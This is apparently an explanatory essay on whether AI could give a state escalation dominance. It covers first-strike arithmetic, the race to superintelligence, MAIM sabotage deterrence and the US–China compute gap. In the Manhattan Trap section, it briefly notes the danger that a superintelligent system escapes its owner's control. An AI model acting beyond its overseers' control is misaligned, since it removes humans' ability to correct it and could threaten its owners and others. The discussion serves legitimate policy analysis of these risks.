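A leading state could also make a series of demands, each too small to be worth a nuclear war. But according to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, no one can reliably predict when a demand will stop seeming small. A leader may tolerate a great deal and then react violently to a minor provocation. The stronger side would need an AI that could predict or manipulate foreign leaders, and according to the essay, leaders with trustworthy AI advisers of their own would probably be hard to manipulate.

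### What a disarming strike requires

On the nuclear rungs, one side would gain the most by destroying the other's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Strategists call an attack that does this completely a "splendid first strike". Against a large nuclear power, it would have to deal with several kinds of target:

- **Silos** stay in one place, but they are so strong that only a very close hit destroys them, and their missiles can launch quickly.
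- **Mobile launchers** are trucks that move between hiding places such as tunnels and bridges.
- **Submarines** can stay under water for months, and one that escapes could carry as many as 200 warheads.
- **Command systems** include deep bunkers, aircraft and many satellites, with several ways to send the same order.

The attacker has to disable all of these at almost the same time, because an attack on one would warn the others. Even destroying the command system might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have told the commander to fire if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system, called Perimeter or Dead Hand, to retaliate if its leaders were dead.

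Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, stressed in an interview with 80,000 Hours that no state could rehearse such an attack. A state can test a missile but cannot practise sinking every enemy submarine at once. Testing malware on a rival's real command network might look like the start of a war, so the attacker would have to rely on a model based on partial knowledge of that network.

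Some arithmetic shows how demanding this is. Suppose a country has 300 launchers with one warhead each, and the attacker has the same independent chance, q, of destroying each launcher. The chance that none survives is q³⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | About 1 in 5 million |
| 99% | 3 | About 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | About 74% |

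Even with a 99.9% chance of destroying each launcher, the attacker has about a one-in-four chance of suffering at least one nuclear explosion. To be 99% sure of escaping, it must miss no more than about one launcher in 30,000. The defender can also build more launchers. If it has 600, the attacker's chance of escaping at the 99.9% rate falls from 74% to about 55%.

Missile defence helps the attacker. If a first strike destroys 99% of the launchers and the attacker's interceptors stop nine in ten of the remaining missiles, only one launcher in 1,000 gets a warhead through, and the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation rises from 5% to 74%. This is why arguments about a first strike usually cover defences too.

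However, real failures would probably not be independent. Suppose the only danger to the attacker is a 1% chance that the defender detects the attack in time and fires all 300 launchers. Each launcher still has a 99% chance of being destroyed, and the average number surviving is still three, but the attacker now has a 99% chance of facing no retaliation and a 1% chance of facing all of it.

Linked failures can also hurt the attacker. Suppose it has a 99.9% chance of success against each launcher, but there is a separate 20% chance that a flaw in its tracking system would let some launchers escape, such as an inability to recognise a type of decoy. Its chance of complete success drops from 74% to 59%. Better missiles could never raise that chance above 80%, and tests of individual missiles would not reveal the flaw.

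### Would deterrence survive?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani, who also made their case in *Foreign Affairs*, think that nuclear deterrence will probably survive. They accept that AI could combine data from many sensors to narrow the search for submarines and launchers. But the sea is vast and noisy, and submarines are becoming quieter. The defender can also respond, often cheaply, by putting nets over roads, building decoy trucks, driving its launchers faster or playing recordings of submarine noise underwater.

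They are also sceptical about missile defence. The United States has discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a nuclear torpedo or a smuggled bomb. They are least certain about cyberattacks on command systems, which might at least delay retaliation while the attacker hunts for the remaining weapons.

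Even an imperfect strike could matter, because limiting the damage an adversary can do raises the risk a state will accept. AI could therefore make a state more willing to climb the escalation ladder long before that state could disarm an adversary. Winter-Levy notes that strategists disagree about how much this would matter, since some think losing two cities is about as unacceptable as losing 20.

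Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, replies that the obstacles to a first strike have mostly been financial. He argues that by the mid-2030s, AI could do so much of the intellectual work in weapons development that military hardware would cost a tenth as much. A leading state could then afford dense networks of radar satellites, underwater drones to follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. In his example, a missile initially costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. If the interceptor cost only $100,000, defence would become cheaper than offence.

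But that is a hundredfold fall in price, and the tenfold saving he forecasts would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. A richer country could still win an arms race at those prices, but only by spending heavily.

Pimpale's evidence for the tenfold saving is also incomplete. At two American rocket companies he examines, research and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI made both free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from production, which includes welding, assembly and materials. Pimpale partly answers this by noting that research and testing make up most of the price of many components. A satellite instrument that sells for over $100,000, for example, may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

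*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that superintelligent AI could automate military research and put one country years, decades or even centuries ahead. In the past, new weapons arrived slowly enough for rivals to protect their arsenals. Even with such a lead, according to the essay, a first strike probably wouldn't work by itself, though a strike combined with missile defence is more plausible. The essay presents deterrence mainly as a way to buy time. China could use that time because it has its own AI industry, so the essay predicts that its deterrent will hold. Russia and the smaller nuclear powers might not be able to, and would eventually lose their independence.

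### Where the two sides part

Both sides could agree that the outcome depends on whether a state can turn progress in AI into weapons faster than its rivals can adapt. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very rapid progress could open dangerous periods in which an arsenal is vulnerable, but they expect testing, military bureaucracy and construction to slow deployment even if the research takes only weeks. A figure cited by their critics supports them on construction. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives a generous official estimate of three years for the planned American missile shield, Golden Dome. Automated factories could shorten that, but the critics' argument would then depend on a revolution in manufacturing as well as in research.

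Secrecy matters because a rival can only respond to what it notices. According to an article from the Modern War Institute, American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles in paper filters, but probably nothing similar would reveal a superintelligence. Winter-Levy notes that a state could secretly get much better at analyzing the satellite images it already collects, but could not hide thousands of interceptors in orbit. So the changes that are easiest to hide are mostly in software, while Pimpale's plan depends heavily on things that everyone can see.

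A secret advantage is also of little use for escalation dominance, because an opponent will not back down from a threat it does not understand. The leading state could reveal its new capability, but that would give the opponent a reason to disperse its launchers or prepare to fire on warning.

Whether such countermeasures would work depends partly on whether AI gives more help to those hiding weapons or those looking for them. According to the Modern War Institute article, AI will help both, since it could produce fake satellite images and drones that imitate submarines. Pimpale thinks a country that is behind in AI would pay more for each new silo than its rival would pay to defeat it. That may be true of silos, but it is less convincing for nets and decoy trucks. Some countermeasures are also dangerous. A government that fears for its arsenal might build an automatic launch system or let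 junior officers launch missiles, which would make accidental war more likely even if no country ever gained a first-strike capability.

Finally, a leader would have to believe that the attack would work. Lalwani asks whether a president, told that an AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty, would stake the country on it. Winter-Levy adds that when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it did not attack the Soviet Union, partly because American leaders thought the public would not tolerate it. Pimpale expects this reluctance to weaken, because more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads and kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. Even then, a president would have to trust an untested system. In a comment on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, its author suggests that authoritarian leaders might need less assurance than democratic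 ones, since they may be more willing to sacrifice their own civilians.

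## Should the United States or China seek dominance through AI?

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage" and that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". The same year Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which he said might lead to an "eternal 1991". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes both men as advocates of racing China to superintelligence. Aschenbrenner and Amodei make a mainly defensive case. If AI is going to let one side dominate the other, they want the democracies to be that side.

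Neither statement uses the term "escalation dominance", which is still used mostly by nuclear strategists and the Air Force. Aschenbrenner's prediction implies dominance on every rung. But Amodei's is more modest, at least if we take his date literally, because in 1991 the United States could crush Iraq's army but could not have disarmed the Soviet Union. Amodei later wrote that because AI can help build better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in Hendrycks and Khoja 2025, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*).

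The US government has adopted some of this thinking. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as capable as the best humans at all cognitive work. They also cite the 2025 AI plan in which the Trump administration called it "imperative" to win the race. But wanting to stay ahead is different from wanting dominance. In November 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That argument doesn't depend on China backing down over anything.

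### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept the premises of the race to superintelligence and ask what a rival who shared them would do. They assume that the first state to build superintelligence gets a decisive military advantage, that states understand this, and that states care most about their own survival. To gain that advantage, a state would need a leap in capability that was too sudden for rivals to keep up with and that undermined their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

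If superintelligence would be powerful enough to justify racing for it, China would see a nearly finished American project as a threat to its existence. It could wait and end up at the mercy of the United States, or it could attack the data centres and chip factories first. An attack might start a war, but Chinese leaders could reason that the United States also wanted to avoid a nuclear exchange, and that a limited strike would not escalate.

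The flaw shown by the three-rung example applies here too. The leading state may expect to dominate every rung once it has superintelligence, but until then its rival can still escalate to a higher rung and might prefer that to conceding. Escalating becomes more attractive to the rival as the leader gets closer to superintelligence.

Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons a rival might not attack the country leading the race to superintelligence. The rival might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing. The leader might hide its progress, but it would have to conceal enormous power use, construction and hiring. Or the rival might think it could still win, but that would mean a close race with no time to spare for safety. Spying by the rival does not help the leader either, because the leader loses its lead if the rival can steal the technology, and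 the rival has more reason to attack if it can't.

The logic is sound, but it shows only that a state would have a motive for war, not that war is likely. The Soviet Union learned about the original Manhattan Project from its spies and copied the bomb instead of attacking the laboratories. The comparison is loose because the Soviet Union and the United States were allies at the time, but it shows that a state can respond to a rival's superweapon by catching up.

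The other two dangers the paper describes would remain even if nobody attacked. The first is that a system able to defeat any military would also threaten its owner if its owner lost control of it, and the very rapid progress needed for a decisive lead would leave the least time to make it safe. The second is the concentration of power at home, which could end American democracy even if the United States won the race. Whoever controlled the system, perhaps one company or one part of the security establishment, would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China, which would make a coup far easier.

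### If the rival races anyway

The obvious objection to holding back is that someone else could gain dominance instead. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which this objection holds. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. In that case, a government that cares about its own survival would build superintelligence.

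They answer that neither side would want to race if it trusted the other to hold back. Their illustrative numbers, from one state's point of view, are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

If p is the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, about 11%. Because this requires very little trust, Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

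But this result depends mostly on the 2, the value of winning alone. If it were 9, holding back would be better only if the state were more than 50% confident that its rival would do the same. If it were 12, racing would be better whatever the rival did. Aschenbrenner would presumably set this value high, while Katzke and Futerman set it low, so they mainly disagree about how likely the winner is to avoid a war, keep control of its AI and remain a democracy.

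Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy after allowing for its dangers and for doubts about whether a winner could dominate. They give each side a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Their conclusion is strictly correct, but with these payoffs racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race.

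Their case therefore rests on a further, more persuasive claim that p is not fixed, because a state that races convinces its rival that it must race too. They cite research from 2025 that found no good evidence that China was then racing to AGI. They decline to say what a state should do if its rival were certain to race regardless.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed an approach that needs less trust, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, each state threatens to sabotage any rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence. They thought states were already drifting towards this and should make it more stable through agreed warnings, inspections and data centres built far from cities.

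In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney ranks the possible attacks by severity. The mildest are cyberattacks on data centres and on the training of new models, followed by deniable sabotage, such as cutting cables, and assassinations of leading researchers. Missile strikes on data centres and power supplies are more severe. The most severe are nuclear attacks, either on AI sites or high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics over a wide area.

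MAIM is close to the opposite of escalation dominance, because it works only if the leading state cannot dominate these steps. Hendrycks and Khoja give several reasons to think it can't. The biggest data centres are too large and too hot to bury easily, most labs have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Protecting everything would take time and money that the leader needs for the race. The sabotage is meant to stop the project before it succeeds, so MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, does not depend on retaliation after an attack.

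However, Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. If he is right, this ladder has a gap between cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. The United States could withstand the cyberattacks and threaten severe retaliation for anything worse. China would then have to choose between giving up and using nuclear weapons, so the United States might have something like escalation dominance after all.

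Delaney breaks the forecast into three claims. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If those attacks happen, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The inputs are one researcher's judgement, but they show how a plan can be likely to fail even when each step is likely to succeed.

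### Knowing when to strike

A state that relies on sabotage has to know when its rival is getting close to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns of both false alarms and missed advances. American spies might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake it for a dash to superintelligence, or they might count the chips correctly and miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that it had trained cheaply and had not tried to hide. Spying could also make things worse, because a state that can monitor a rival's project has much of the access it needs to steal from it.

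Timing is another difficulty for MAIM. Under the proposal, states would act against an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help. David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, objected that the recursion could finish in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections have it taking months to years, and that inspections would let states agree on earlier limits.

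Critics also doubt that the limit is clear enough. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points out that nuclear deterrence has an obvious red line, a nuclear attack. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likewise finds that the proposal fails the conditions for stable deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack without saying how devastating it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But a national blackout would be an obvious event to react to, whereas a lab going from automating 80% of its research last year to 90% this year would not.

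The most serious worry about MAIM is escalation. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself, since frightened states would consider sabotage anyway. This is a fair reply to critics who assume that states would be calm without MAIM. It is less convincing if AI advances gradually, as Mazarr expects, because a doctrine of sabotage would then add a danger that could have been avoided.

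Mazarr proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI, keep up with each other's progress, and disperse and protect their data centres. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also put resilience ahead of winning or slowing the race. Protecting data centres conflicts directly with MAIM, which needs them to stay vulnerable. Which approach is safer depends on whether one state could suddenly pull far ahead. If it could, protected data centres would make its bid for dominance harder to stop.

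### How big is the American lead?

The United States' largest lead over China in AI is in computing capacity. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that it has roughly 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, and expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Nvidia's chips will supply about 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei's, and think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

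These figures overstate the gap between the countries. Nvidia sells its chips around the world, and Chinese companies can rent foreign computers. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports a forecast that this rented capacity will grow from the equivalent of 1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. In mid-November the US Commerce Department moved to restrict such access, so the forecast may be too high.

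China does better on data centres and electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the United States and over 24 in China. These figures include data centres not built for AI. *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026) argues that China's construction of power plants could help it narrow the gap with the United States. But China can use that electricity for AI only if it has enough good chips.

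The gap in model quality is much smaller. Everlyn and colleagues place China at the frontier, citing GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which anyone can download and run. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney judged that the two countries were probably only months apart. Comparisons of public models could miss a larger lead if a lab keeps its best systems private, but a lead cannot make a rival back down if the rival doesn't know about it.

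Copying helps a country that is behind in AI. Its companies can train their models on the answers of a rival's model, a technique called distillation, or the state can steal the model outright. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, and only level 5 would stop a determined, well-funded state. But a country still needs computers to run a copied model. If two countries have the same model and one has ten times the computing capacity, it can run ten times as many copies, which matters a great deal if the copies are doing weapons research. The American lead in chips is therefore harder to copy than the lead in models.

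Armed forces also have to put AI to use, as the Pentagon has started to do with Maven. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who doubt that states can quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. In their view, strength still depends largely on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones. If Ding and Dafoe are right, a lead in chips would take years to produce a military advantage, and China could use those years to catch up.

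The evidence supports an American lead that is worth having, especially in computing capacity. It does not support planning on dominance.

### Beijing's view and the talks

The two governments also see the lead differently. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips. But according to Mazarr, most reports on official Chinese thinking agree that Chinese experts don't see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They expect a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model, and in which open models could win China influence abroad. Still, China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030.

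Katzke and Futerman write that Chinese nuclear strategists emphasise "asymmetric strategic stability", in which each power stays vulnerable to the other even if one is stronger. If China thinks this way, it does not need dominance, but it cannot let the United States have it. This is a Western account of Chinese thinking, though, and Beijing's own statements on the recent talks have been brief.

President Trump and President Xi met in Washington in September 2026. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two sides agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents, and China's foreign ministry said they would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level and military contacts as an effort to make stability "more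 durable and institutionalized". Such contacts would help with the accidents and misunderstandings that worried Schelling, whichever side is ahead.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by "SI". The administration uses this term for AI in general, a usage that CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) traces to the September summit, so the agreement is not specifically about superintelligence. Bessent also gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This might cover only the decision to start a campaign, whereas the broader version could cover every drone strike.

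According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how the agreement will work. Even the broader version would leave both countries free to seek superiority. Admiral Cooper said that humans made the final decision to shoot in the war with Iran, so American forces could have fought that war in much the same way under the agreement.
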